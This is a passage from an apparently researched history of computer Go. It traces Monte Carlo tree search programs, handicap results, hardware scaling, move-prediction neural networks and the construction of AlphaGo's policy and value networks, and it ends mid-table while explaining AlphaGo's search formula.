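| December 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 | Crazy Stone |
| February 2009 | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 | MoGo |
| November 2010 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 5 | Zen |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 | Zen |
| March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | Crazy Stone |

The handicap fell by three stones in the first six months and by only two in the next three years. It was still four in March 2014, when Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, another 9 dan. The list is a rough guide, because it leaves out the programs' losses and the professionals differ in strength. Server ranks, which are based on many more games, show steadier progress. Zen, a Japanese program, gained close to one dan a year on KGS from 2009 and held 6 dan there in November 2013. Couëtoux and colleagues put Zen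 about four stones behind the top professionals.

Programs were closer to professional strength on the small 9 by 9 board. MoGo beat Catalin Taranu, a 5 dan professional, in an even game in March 2008. In August 2009 it beat Fan Hui, who would lose to AlphaGo on the full-size board six years later. But programs were still not clearly superior to professionals on the small board, and Zen lost six games in a row to three of them in November 2012.

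Small groups did nearly all of this work. Individuals or pairs wrote Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, and university groups wrote MoGo and Fuego, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody had put a large, well-funded team on MCTS, so the slowdown after 2009 doesn't show that such a team would have failed.

### What faster computers bought

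MCTS made better hardware useful to Go programmers again. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006 because the programs had no good way to use the extra power. With UCT, programmers could run more rollouts and spread them over many processors.

Grace collected two experiments on how much extra rollouts helped. In one, Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly varied the number of rollouts per move in their program Pachi and measured its rating against another program. A 2008 experiment did the same for MoGo and a weaker program called FatMan. In both, doubling the rollouts added roughly 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, enough to win about 64% of games against the version with half as many. The gain was smaller at higher levels. Knowledge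 could also replace much of the hardware. In the 2008 experiment, MoGo with 64 rollouts was about as strong as FatMan with 1,024, so MoGo's better method was worth four doublings.

Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, and judges the hardware data consistent with hardware causing about half of that improvement. Half looks a little high for the MCTS years. One stone is worth 200 to 230 points on the rating scale of DeepMind's later tournament. If processor power doubles every two years and each doubling adds 100 points, hardware contributes 50 points a year, or about a quarter of a stone. Hardware could account for half only if programmers doubled their computing power every year. Some may have done so for a while by moving from single processors to clusters.

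MoGo's results against itself show how quickly the gains shrank. Couëtoux and colleagues give the share of games it won with twice as many rollouts as its opponent. The Elo equivalents are in brackets:

| Rollouts per move for the slower side | 9 by 9 board | 19 by 19 board |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% (156) | 90.5% (392) |
| 4,000 | 68.7% (137) | 84.5% (295) |
| 16,000 | 66.5% (119) | 80.2% (243) |
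| 256,000 | 61.0% (78) | 58.5% (60) |

On the full-size board, doubling the computation was worth almost two stones at the bottom of this range and about a quarter of a stone at the top. Even these figures may overstate the benefit of faster hardware, because a program's slower copy has the same blind spots and is unlikely to exploit them.

### Positions that more rollouts don't solve

In 2013 Shih-Chieh Huang and Martin Müller tested most of the leading Go programs on positions that MCTS programs misjudge. One type of position contains two groups that are both safe as long as their owner answers each attack correctly. A human player reads out the two local fights separately. Couëtoux and colleagues report that very few of the programs had enough knowledge in their rollouts to do well on this type of position.

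For example, suppose White wins if two groups both live, and correct play saves both. In the rollouts, White's careless replies let each group die 30% of the time. If the two fights are independent, White wins 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the rollouts, so the program evaluates a won position as roughly even. More rollouts only make the 49% estimate more precise. The tree can correct the mistake if it grows deep enough to contain both fights. But it searches the whole board at once, and either player can interrupt one fight with a move in the other, so the combined lines soon become too long to search.

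Huang and Müller's other type was seki, where two opposing groups both survive because whichever player attacks first loses stones. A rollout policy that doesn't detect seki will often make the losing attack.

Capturing races cause similar trouble. Two groups try to capture each other by filling the empty points next to the enemy's stones, and the side that finishes first wins. Humans count the empty points. If a player has eight to fill and the order doesn't matter, there are 8! = 40,320 equivalent orders, and MCTS wastes rollouts comparing them. Couëtoux and colleagues write that no MCTS program could reliably tell a race that needed an immediate move from one that was already decided.

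Programmers responded by putting more knowledge into the rollouts, as in Zen. Each new rule took skill to write and time to compute, and rollouts had to run at roughly a microsecond per move. Some useful knowledge came from statistics on human games, but much of it was hand-written. Couëtoux and colleagues conclude that encoding human expertise remained the main bottleneck, just as it had been for the classical programs. MCTS had removed the need for a hand-written evaluation function on the small board, but by 2013 programmers again needed to encode knowledge by hand, this time in the rollouts.

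### How far more processors could have carried plain MCTS

In 2013, programs trailed top professionals by four stones, or some 800 to 900 Elo points. DeepMind's tournament later placed Crazy Stone 979 points below Fan Hui, a similar gap. If each doubling of computing power had kept adding 100 points, closing a gap of 800 to 1,000 points would have taken eight to ten doublings, or 250 to 1,000 times the hardware. At one doubling every two years, a program with no other improvements would have caught up between about 2029 and 2033.

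That is the optimistic case. At the 60 points per doubling that MoGo gained at the top of its range, closing the same gap takes 13 to 17 doublings, which moves the date to about 2040 or later. The gain was also still falling, by about 30% with each doubling between 16,000 and 256,000 rollouts. If it kept falling at that rate, all the doublings after 256,000 rollouts would add only about 200 points in total, or one stone. This last estimate is weak because it extrapolates from two measurements of one program, and a program with better rollouts would probably have gained more from extra hardware. But it shows that plain MCTS might never have reached professional level on any computer.

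A rich laboratory could have bought the processors for a thousandfold increase at once, but part of their power would have been wasted. MCTS uses the results of earlier rollouts to decide where to run the next one. A thousand processors working at the same time don't yet have each other's results, so many of them explore the same moves. Programmers partly remedied this by recording a temporary loss for each move under examination, which steered other processors elsewhere. On clusters, MoGo kept a separate tree on each machine and exchanged statistics between them about three times a second. None of this helped in positions where the rollouts themselves were wrong.

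### The forecasts

In 1997, just after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a New York Times reporter that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. The reporter recalled the forecast after the Lee Sedol match, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui eighteen years after Hut's forecast, but he had no obvious reason to expect that. Classical programs were gaining perhaps a stone a year from a very low level, and nobody knew how to make good use of faster computers in Go.

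Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, predicted in 2007 that a machine could play Go at world-champion level within ten years, and AlphaGo did so in nine. Hsu expected this to come from the intensive search that had worked in chess, run on much faster hardware. The Numenware blog post *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* objected that he was returning to Deep Blue's combination of search and evaluation when UCT was plainly the more promising direction. The blogger was right about the following years, since by 2013 every strong Go program used MCTS. Hsu's forecast is therefore only weak evidence that hardware was the deciding factor, because he gave a poor argument for a good date.

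In a May 2014 *Wired* article that DeepMind later cited, Coulom guessed that a program would win without a handicap in perhaps ten years, though he said he disliked making predictions. AlphaGo did so seventeen months later. Schaeffer was closer, as he thought in 2014 that a win over the best players might come soon, but he gave no date.

Coulom's guess of ten years was reasonable given what he knew. At Grace's rate of one stone a year, programs would have closed the four-stone gap of 2013 by about 2017. With hardware improvements alone, they would have needed until 2029 or later, even on the optimistic assumption. Since the handicap had been stuck at four stones for two years, a forecaster had good reason to choose a date between these two. AlphaGo arrived about two years earlier than Grace's rate implied and more than eight years earlier than Coulom guessed. Neither estimate allowed for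 a new kind of evaluation, and according to computer-go.info, Go programmers began to consider deep neural networks only in late 2014.

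## 2006 to 2015: neural networks learn to predict expert moves

While Go programmers were writing knowledge into rollouts by hand, a few researchers tried to extract it from game records by training programs to predict an expert's next move. This is a classification task in which the classes are the 361 points of the board. Given a position, the program assigns each point a probability, so a trained move predictor is a policy. Researchers test it on games they left out of the training data. Its accuracy is the share of positions in which the expert played the point with the highest probability. Random guessing among 250 legal moves would score 0.4%. No program could score 100%, because strong players often disagree about the best move.

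A neural network computes a score z for every point and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b), summing over all points b.

Suppose only three points are possible moves, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the expert chose the second point, training raises its score in proportion to 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.67 and 0.09. It does so by slightly changing the weights throughout the network, and repeats this over millions of positions. Each position has its own right answer, the expert's move, whereas a game of self-play gives one result for all its moves.

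### Convolution and depth

The network receives the board as a stack of 19 by 19 planes, like the colour channels of a photograph. One plane might mark the player's own stones, another the opponent's. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across these planes. At each point it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the results.

For example, a 3 by 3 filter might give a weight of 1 to an enemy stone on each of the four neighbouring points and 0 to everything else, after which the layer subtracts 3. The result is 1 where the enemy holds all four neighbours, and zero or less everywhere else. A rectifier then replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving a plane that marks only the points with four enemy neighbours. A layer with 128 filters produces 128 such planes. Training sets the weights, and each filter uses the same weights at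 every point on the board, so the network can recognise a shape anywhere after learning it in one corner.

A 3 by 3 layer covers only a point and its immediate neighbours. The next layer filters the first layer's output, so it covers 5 by 5 points of the original board, and each further layer adds one point in every direction. With one 5 by 5 layer followed by eleven 3 by 3 layers, a stone 13 points away can affect a prediction. One huge filter could reach as far, but it would only add up the stones with fixed weights, and whether a Go group lives depends on how stones combine.

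### Stored patterns and a small network

*Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (Stern, Herbrich and Graepel, 2006) described a program that predicted expert moves by matching patterns of stones, without a neural network. Each pattern was an exact arrangement of stones around a move, in one of 14 sizes up to the whole board. The program searched 181,000 professional games, or about 45 million moves, and kept 12 million patterns that experts had played more than once. It then learned a value for each pattern, on the assumption that an expert plays the most valuable one available. In 4,400 other games, it ranked the expert's move first 34% of the time and in its top ten 76%. Go players who tried the program estimated its strength at 10 to 15 kyu.

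In the opening, the program could often match the whole board to a position from an earlier game, and its prediction was then almost always right. Its predictions became worse later in the game, when it could match only small patterns because no earlier game contained the same large arrangement. A neural network doesn't need an exact match, so it can in principle apply what it has learned to positions nobody has played before.

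*Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (Coulom, 2007) reached 34.9% accuracy in predicting expert moves after training on only 652 games. Crazy Stone's patterns came from this method. Wistuba and colleagues (2012) warn that researchers had obtained such figures under very different conditions, so a difference of about one percentage point means little.

In *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2008), Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair of the University of Toronto used convolutional networks to predict professional moves. Their typical network had a layer of fifteen 7 by 7 filters followed by a single 5 by 5 filter, according to Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). One such network predicted 34.6% of the moves correctly, and several networks together predicted 36.9%. When Sutskever and Nair removed the previous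 moves from the input, the single network's accuracy fell to 21.8%, probably because it had largely learned that experts tend to reply close to the last move.

Go programmers had little reason to use this network, because Coulom's patterns already predicted moves equally well and Crazy Stone could compute them quickly enough to use them in rollouts. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) says the network also could not play Go at a reasonable level.

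### Two large networks in one month

In December 2014 two groups published much larger networks. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh trained an eight-layer network, with up to 64 filters per layer, on 14.7 million positions. Training took about four days on one Nvidia GTX 780, a graphics card made for computer games. The network predicted 41.1% of moves in professional games. A network with the same design predicted 44.4% when trained and tested on games between strong players on the KGS server.

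Clark and Storkey left the previous moves out of their network's input. A program and its opponents make worse moves than experts do, so the researchers thought a network that kept playing near the last move would do badly. Their 41.1% should therefore be compared with the 21.8% from 2008.

The other group was Chris Maddison, a student at Toronto; Aja Huang and David Silver of DeepMind; and Sutskever, who had moved to Google Brain. They used 50 GPUs to train a network with 12 layers of 128 filters on 27.4 million KGS positions. It predicted the expert's move 55.2% of the time, and the move was among its ten most likely choices 94% of the time. Huang, a 6-dan amateur, correctly guessed about 52% of a sample of the same moves, with a margin of error of nearly six points.

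AlphaGo's network later predicted 57.0% of expert moves. Google DeepMind gave the previous record as 44%, which was the best figure from any other group, but its own researchers had published a figure of 55.2% more than a year earlier.

Maddison and colleagues also trained smaller versions and let each one play GNU Go by always choosing its most likely move:

| Layers | Filters per layer | Accuracy | Games won against GNU Go |
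|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

An increase of 18 percentage points in accuracy took the network from losing almost every game to winning almost every game, a gain of about 1,200 Elo points by the standard formula. More than half of that gain came from widening the three-layer network from 16 filters to 128, which needs over 20 times as much computation per position.

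Accuracy is an imperfect guide to strength, though. One of Clark and Storkey's smaller networks predicted only 36.8% of professional moves, yet it won about 70% of its games against GNU Go. The move predictor in Aya, a Monte Carlo program, was 38.8% accurate but won only 6% when it played without search. Clark and Storkey suggest that leaving the previous moves out of the input helped their networks play well. Maddison's group called this an interesting hypothesis but did not test it.

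The 12-layer network won 47% of its games against Pachi, a strong MCTS program, when Pachi ran 10,000 rollouts per move. With 100,000 rollouts per move, Pachi won 89%. Clark and Storkey's best networks won 12% to 14% of their games against Fuego, another MCTS program, and Clark and Storkey estimated the networks' strength at 4 to 5 kyu. None of the networks in either study looked ahead. They sometimes misjudged whether a large group was alive, a mistake that search could help correct.

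But the network was far too slow to use at every step of a search. Maddison and colleagues could run about 47,000 rollouts a second on one machine, while its GPU took 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, or about 850 positions a second. They therefore used the network only for positions newly added to the tree, and let the search continue while the GPU worked, using the network's recommendations once they arrived. With 10,000 rollouts per move, this combination won 68% of its games against the network alone, and with 100,000 it won 87%.

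### Darkforest

Facebook's AI laboratory began its own Go program, Darkforest, in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu did most of the work. Their paper, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), describes a network that again had 12 layers but up to 384 filters in each. They trained it on four Nvidia K40m GPUs in one machine. It played well after about two weeks of training, and its accuracy reached 57.1% after a much longer run.

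Tian and Zhu also trained networks to predict the next three moves instead of one, so that each position provided more information. This hardly changed the accuracy for the next move, but it raised the share of games won against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts by 10 to 15 percentage points.

Without search, Darkforest's first version won 27% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts, compared with 11% for Maddison's network. The best version, which had learned from professional games and predicted three moves, won 73%. Much of the improvement came from the network's size. When Tian and Zhu trained a network with about as many weights as Maddison's, it did about as well against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts.

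The first version went online on KGS at the end of August 2015, less than four months after the reported start of the project. The best version, still without search, settled at 3 dan. It made good moves across the whole board but sometimes lost a large group in a local fight. It also occasionally misread a ladder, a chase that runs diagonally across the board and can depend on a single distant stone. The network could take such a stone into account with its 12 layers, but ladders were too rare in the training games for it to learn them reliably. Tian and Zhu added a small separate search to handle ladders.

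They then combined the network with MCTS. This version used 44 GPUs to run 75,000 rollouts in 13 seconds for each move, and held a 5 dan rank on KGS by early 2016. A larger version with 64 GPUs came third in a KGS tournament for programs in January 2016, and would have won but for a bug in its time management. Zen had reached 6 dan on the same server in 2013 without a deep network.

Darkforest is the best evidence from outside DeepMind of what a deep policy network and MCTS could do without a value network. It was about as strong as the best existing programs and still far from professional level, even with dozens of GPUs. It won one of two games against a 6-dan professional who gave it four handicap stones.

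The test was not ideal, because Darkforest's search made crude use of the network. It considered only the three to five most likely moves and did not use their probabilities when choosing among them. If the only move that saved a group was not among these, no number of rollouts could find it. Tian and Zhu also tried a learned rollout policy with 25% accuracy, but it worked worse than Pachi's hand-written rules. Gelly and Silver had found a similar result with RLGO in 2007.

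### Why six years passed

Stern's group had 181,000 professional games in 2006, more than the 160,000 KGS games that Maddison's group used, so a lack of data did not cause the delay between the 2008 network and those of 2014.

New training methods explain little of it either. Many networks of the 1990s and 2000s used smooth functions such as tanh. Later ones used rectifiers, which often make deep networks easier to train, but Clark and Storkey found them only slightly better than tanh. Clark and Storkey also didn't use dropout, a technique published in 2012 that switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising the examples. Both groups started from small random weights and used fairly ordinary gradient descent.

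Clark and Storkey's own design improvements mattered more, but mainly in small networks. The most useful one forced the network to treat mirror images of a position alike, which raised the accuracy of a five-layer network by almost two percentage points. Maddison's group found that a similar constraint added one point in a three-layer network but nothing in a larger six-layer one.

The smallest network in Maddison's table gives a rough measure of how much methods had improved by 2014. It had three layers of 16 filters, not much more than Sutskever and Nair's 2008 network, but its designers could draw on what had been learned since. It predicted 37.5% of KGS moves. Judging by Clark and Storkey's two results, KGS moves seem to be about three percentage points easier to predict than professional ones, so this corresponds to about 34% on professional games, compared with Sutskever and Nair's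 34.6%. The conversion is crude because it relies on a different network, but it suggests that better methods made little difference at this size.

Size is a much better explanation. The 12-layer network performs about 630 million multiplications per position, roughly 300 times as many as Sutskever and Nair's design, which performs about 2 million if it receives seven input planes. Even in 2014, both groups could have built more accurate networks with more computing power. Clark and Storkey write that running time was their main limit, and that deeper and wider networks were nearly always more accurate. In Maddison's group, a 10-layer network did almost as well on new positions as on its training data, which suggests that the data could have supported a larger network.

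GPUs made networks of this size practical because they can perform thousands of similar calculations at once, and a convolutional layer consists almost entirely of such calculations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for writing general programs for its GPUs, but researchers still had to write efficient code for neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Geoffrey Hinton's at Toronto, wrote such code for convolutional networks. Summify's summary of Sutskever's interview on Lex Fridman's podcast lists that code among the advances that made large networks trainable.

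In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a large convolutional network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs. It beat the older methods by a wide margin. Sutskever later said in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* that the data and the network had been "a great fit for GPUs". By 2014 other researchers had halved its error rate, mostly with deeper networks.

The ImageNet result also gave people a reason to try deep networks in Go. In a *New Scientist* interview, *How an intern helped build the AI that shook the world* (2026), Maddison recalls Sutskever's argument that a network should be able to learn a good policy for Go. An expert can often pick a good move within half a second of seeing the board, which leaves time for roughly one pass through the brain's visual system, and ImageNet had shown that networks could imitate what the visual system does in one pass.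 The argument convinced Maddison, who joined Google Brain as an intern in the summer of 2014. Silver likewise told *Communications of the ACM* that deep learning had made another attempt at Go look promising.

Few people would have believed this in 2008. According to Maclean's, in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*, the AI establishment had dismissed neural networks after their popularity in the 1980s. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Sutskever says that even researchers in the field had not yet realised the importance of scale when he entered it. In O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he says that training networks one layer at a time was then extremely popular, and that he became convinced only later that a very large, deep network with enough data would almost certainly work.

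Results in Go also gave researchers no sign that larger networks would play well. Until 2014, move predictors correctly predicted between a quarter and two fifths of expert moves and played badly. In Maddison's table, playing strength rises steeply only above that range. A network twice the size of the 2008 one might have been a percentage point or two more accurate and still have lost nearly every game to GNU Go.

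Hardware probably explains part of the six-year delay, and belief another part. Clark and Storkey's smaller network, which won 70% of its games against GNU Go, took about a day to train. On a machine 50 times slower, training would have taken seven weeks, too long for a researcher who needs to try many designs. On one 10 times slower, it would have taken ten days, which a patient student could have managed. By 2012 hardware was no longer a good explanation, because the ImageNet network had been trained on GPUs with software that would have worked equally well for a Go board. The last two years of the delay therefore seem to be the time it took people to see the connection between image recognition and Go and do the work. DeepMind was working on Go for part of that time. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that its project began in 2013.

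### Three groups and some familiar names

Three groups published large move-prediction networks within a year, but only two developed them independently. Maddison's group learned of Clark and Storkey's work after finishing its own experiments, while Tian and Zhu built on both groups' papers. In April 2015 Detlef Schmicker also released a trained Go network to other programmers on the Computer-Go forum, though Tian and Zhu's program, Darkforest, later beat it in at least 99 games out of 100.

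Two groups made the same discovery independently in the same month, probably because GPU software and the example of ImageNet had both become available not long before. Without DeepMind, other researchers would still have had strong, though somewhat weaker, move predictors by the end of 2014. Clark and Storkey, a university group with one gaming card, had reached 44%, and nothing in the design of the 55% network was secret or especially hard to think of. DeepMind's money probably brought this part of AlphaGo forward by months, since it paid for 50 GPUs.

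Thore Graepel, from the 2006 pattern study, and Sutskever, from the 2008 network, co-wrote the 2016 AlphaGo article with Maddison, Huang and others. Their return to the problem is evidence that people had already thought of learning a policy from expert games. It does little to show whether hardware or investment explains the timing, because Graepel and Sutskever had joined Google by then, and Google had both the machines and the money to hire people who knew the problem.

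## 2014 to October 2015: how AlphaGo was built and what each part added

By December 2014 DeepMind had a policy network that chose good moves without looking ahead. The team still evaluated positions with rollouts, which were inaccurate in the local fights and capturing races that had limited MCTS programs. By October 2015 it had added a second network that evaluated positions directly, and a search that combined both networks with rollouts. Julian Schrittwieser, who built AlphaGo with Silver and colleagues, credits the networks with the large gain in strength and says training them was the main difficulty.

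The training had three main stages:

| Stage | Training data | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network, from human games | 28.4 million positions | 50 | about 3 weeks |
| Policy network, improved by self-play | 1.28 million games | 50 | 1 day |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | 50 | 1 week |

These times do not include playing the 30 million games that supplied the value network's positions, and DeepMind did not report how long that took.

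### A policy network from human games

The policy network had 13 layers and was similar in design to the 12-layer network of December 2014. Silver and colleagues trained it to predict the moves of players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server, and held back a million positions for testing.

The network AlphaGo used against Fan Hui predicted 55.4% of expert moves. It had 192 filters per layer and processed positions in one orientation at a time. DeepMind's headline accuracy of 57.0% came from a larger network, which had 256 filters per layer and averaged its outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of each position. The 2014 network of Maddison and colleagues had been almost as accurate as the match network, so better prediction explains little of what AlphaGo gained in 2015.

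DeepMind chose a policy network with 192 filters over a more accurate one with 256 because it was faster, taking 4.8 milliseconds per evaluation instead of 7.1. The larger network won 67% of games when both played without search, but only 55% when each guided AlphaGo's search, because the slower network could process fewer positions in the same time. Averaging over eight board orientations produced the most accurate network but raised the evaluation time to 55 milliseconds, and AlphaGo won only 5% of its games with it against the match version. Faster hardware would have made the larger networks more attractive, so the computing power available during play limited the quality of the policy as well as the size of the search.

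The network received 48 planes of information about the board. Four described the stones, and eight recorded how recently each stone had been played. Most of the others counted liberties (the empty points next to a string of stones) and possible captures. Two gave the results of a small conventional search for ladders, which Darkforest's network had sometimes misread. AlphaGo's policy therefore still contained some hand-written Go knowledge.

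Silver and colleagues also trained networks of the same size on fewer planes. The last two columns give the share of games that each version won against the match network:

| Input | Accuracy | Won without search | Won with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones only | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| Stones and recent moves | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| All 48 planes | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

Clark and Storkey had suspected that giving a network the recent moves would improve its predictions more than its play. These results largely support them for a network playing without search. The recent moves added seven points of accuracy but raised its share of wins only from 25% to 30%. The tactical planes added less than one point of accuracy but much more strength. Recent moves helped more when the network guided a search, perhaps because a search can rule out the network's bad suggestions.

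### A fast policy for rollouts

The policy network was far too slow to play rollouts. By DeepMind's figures, it took about 3 milliseconds to choose a move, so a game of 200 moves would take 0.6 seconds. DeepMind trained a second, much simpler policy that took 2 microseconds per move, or 0.4 milliseconds for the same game. This policy scored each candidate move by adding up weights for small patterns around it and around the previous move, much as Coulom had done in 2007. After training on 8 million positions from Tygem, another Go server, it predicted 24.2% of expert moves.

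AlphaGo's rollouts used less hand-written knowledge than those of the best other MCTS programs. DeepMind partly made up for this by having the program store strong replies to local patterns that it found during tree search. It usually played a stored reply whenever the same pattern came up in a rollout. Otherwise the team left the rollouts fairly crude and relied on the value network for better judgement.

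### Improving the policy through self-play

A network that predicts human moves learns to imitate experts, including their mistakes. To train it to win, DeepMind copied the policy network and let the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training rule changed the weights ρ for every move a that the network had played in a position s:

Δρ ∝ z ∂log p(a|s)/∂ρ.

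Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave the move, and z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and happens to play the second. If it wins, training raises that move's score in proportion to 1 − 0.24, or 0.76, as it would if an expert had chosen the move. If it loses, training lowers the score by the same amount. One game is weak evidence, because winners also play bad moves, but over many games good moves occur more often on the winning side. Ronald Williams had published this rule in 1992.

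After playing 10,000 batches of 128 games, the network won more than 80% of its games against the original network, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an MCTS program that ran 100,000 rollouts per move. Silver and colleagues compare this with the 11% that the 2014 network won. That comparison probably overstates the effect of self-play, since Darkforest's best network won 73% against Pachi at the same setting after learning only from professional games.

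AlphaGo played worse when its search used the network improved by self-play than when it used the original network, which imitated human players. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play trains a network to concentrate on the single best one. Gelly and Silver had met a similar problem in 2007, when a stronger policy made their rollouts less useful. DeepMind therefore used the original network to choose which moves to search, and the self-play network mainly to produce games for training a value network.

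### Why the value network first failed

The value network had nearly the same layers as the policy network but output a single number v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training adjusted its weights to reduce the squared difference between v and the actual result z.

DeepMind first trained the value network on complete human games from KGS. Its average error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on positions from games it had not seen, so much of its apparent skill did not carry over to new games. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) halves the squared difference between the predicted and actual results when it repeats DeepMind's measurement, so a network that calls every position even scores 0.5. If DeepMind also did this, a network that was 75% sure of the winner every time, and right 75% of the time, would have an error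 of 0.37, and for an error of 0.19 both figures would be 89%.

The cause was overfitting, meaning that a network memorises its training examples and learns too little that applies to new ones. The KGS collection had 29.4 million positions, but they came from only 160,000 games, or about 184 positions per game. All the positions in a game share one result, and each differs from the next by a single move, so the value network effectively had closer to 160,000 examples than 29 million. A network of this design has about 4 million weights, or 25 for every game.

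Games are also easy to memorise because stones never move. An unusual arrangement in one corner after 40 moves is normally still there after 150, so it can identify the game. If White won, the network can lower its error on more than a hundred training positions just by associating the arrangement with a White win, without learning which groups are alive or who has more territory. In a new game, the arrangement is missing or has nothing to do with the result.

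The policy network avoided this problem when trained on the same games because almost every position had its own answer, the expert's next move. Its accuracy was 58.0% on the training positions and 55.4% on the test positions, a comparatively small difference.

### Thirty million games

Using only one position from each human game would have kept any game's result from appearing more than once in the training data, but it would have left only 160,000 positions, far too few for a network of this size. DeepMind needed tens of millions of separate games, so it had the program play them against itself.

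For each game, the program picked a random move number U between 1 and 450. The policy network trained on human games played the first U − 1 moves, the program played one random legal move, and the self-play network then played both sides to the end. DeepMind kept only the position just after the random move, together with the game's result. Silver and colleagues say that the first two phases made the positions more varied. The random move probably also helped because a search has to evaluate the results of many bad moves, which are rare in games between good players.

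After training on 30 million such positions, the network had an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on test data. The gap between the two had shrunk from 0.18 to 0.008, so the network was no longer memorising much. The test error also fell from 0.37 to 0.234, but the first figure comes from human games and the second apparently from self-play. The program played its games to the end, while human players often resign, so the new test set probably contained more late positions in which the winner was easy to predict. Wu and colleagues followed the same procedure with their own networks and got an average error of 0.354 on human games. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from easier test positions.

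Comparing the value network with rollouts on human games is a better test of its quality. At every stage of the game, the network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 rollouts by the fast policy. It came close to the accuracy of 100 rollouts by the self-play policy network, with 15,000 times less computation. That factor is consistent with 100 rollouts of about 150 moves each, which would need 15,000 network evaluations. The value network learns from millions of finished games during training, so it needs only one evaluation per position during play.

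### Whether the cure needed an idea or computing power

Solving this problem required recognizing that the number of games mattered more than the number of positions, and that a program could generate the missing games. Tesauro's backgammon program had learned from self-play in the early 1990s, but it used every position of each game. DeepMind used only one position per game, which is practical only when generating games takes little computation.

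At 250 moves per game, 30 million games would need about 7.5 billion evaluations of a large network, which was a lot of computation in 2015. Wu and colleagues, a university group in Taiwan, spent about three weeks on this step with four GTX 980 Ti gaming cards. Training each value network took another two weeks, so a single well-equipped machine could do both steps in about five weeks once the policy networks were ready. On cards ten times slower, it would have taken almost a year, with a high risk that the first attempt would fail.

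Other Go programmers read DeepMind's article as soon as it appeared in January 2016, and their reactions suggest that both the idea of a value network and the computing power to train one had been scarce. In *Game Over*, a thread on the Computer-Go mailing list, Coulom (2016) called the value network the most original idea in the article. Hideki Kato replied that he had once imagined such a network but had not thought anyone could train it in practice, and was surprised by the computing power of the cloud. Brian Sheppard, the author of a leading Scrabble program, knew of earlier attempts to evaluate whole Go positions, such as NeuroGo, but none had given him confidence that the approach could work inside MCTS. These are recollections from just after the event, but Kato's is useful because he had the idea and dropped it as too computationally demanding.

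The overfitting could also be avoided with less computation, although DeepMind published the method only in October 2017. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network to predict both the expert's move and the winner. They used the same kind of human games that had caused the overfitting, but multiplied the error on the winner by 0.01. Most of the training then went into predicting moves, which differ in almost every position, so memorising results did little to reduce the total error. The network predicted winners substantially better than AlphaGo's earlier value network, without any self-play.

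So the 30 million games were necessary for DeepMind's first solution, but perhaps not for others. The 2017 network also had a newer and more powerful design, so its success doesn't prove that the same trick would have worked in 2014. But it weakens the argument that a useful value network had to wait until somebody could generate tens of millions of games.

### How the search used both networks

AlphaGo's search kept the basic loop of MCTS but chose moves in the tree by a different formula. In position s, it selected the move a with the highest value of

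Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives to the move before any search. N(s, a) is the visit count, the number of simulations that have tried the move. Q(s, a) is the average result of those simulations, from −1 to +1. The sum adds up the visits to all moves in the position, and the constant c was 5. A move with a high prior starts with a large bonus, which shrinks as the program tries the move. Christopher Rosin had published a similar rule in 2011.

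When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo judged the position there in two ways. The value network gave an estimate v, and a rollout with the fast policy gave a result z of +1 or −1. The program combined them as

V = (1 − λ) v + λ z,

with a mixing weight λ of 0.5. It then used V to update the averages of all the moves that the simulation had followed in the tree.

Suppose AlphaGo has run 100 simulations from a position, and consider four of its moves:

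| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
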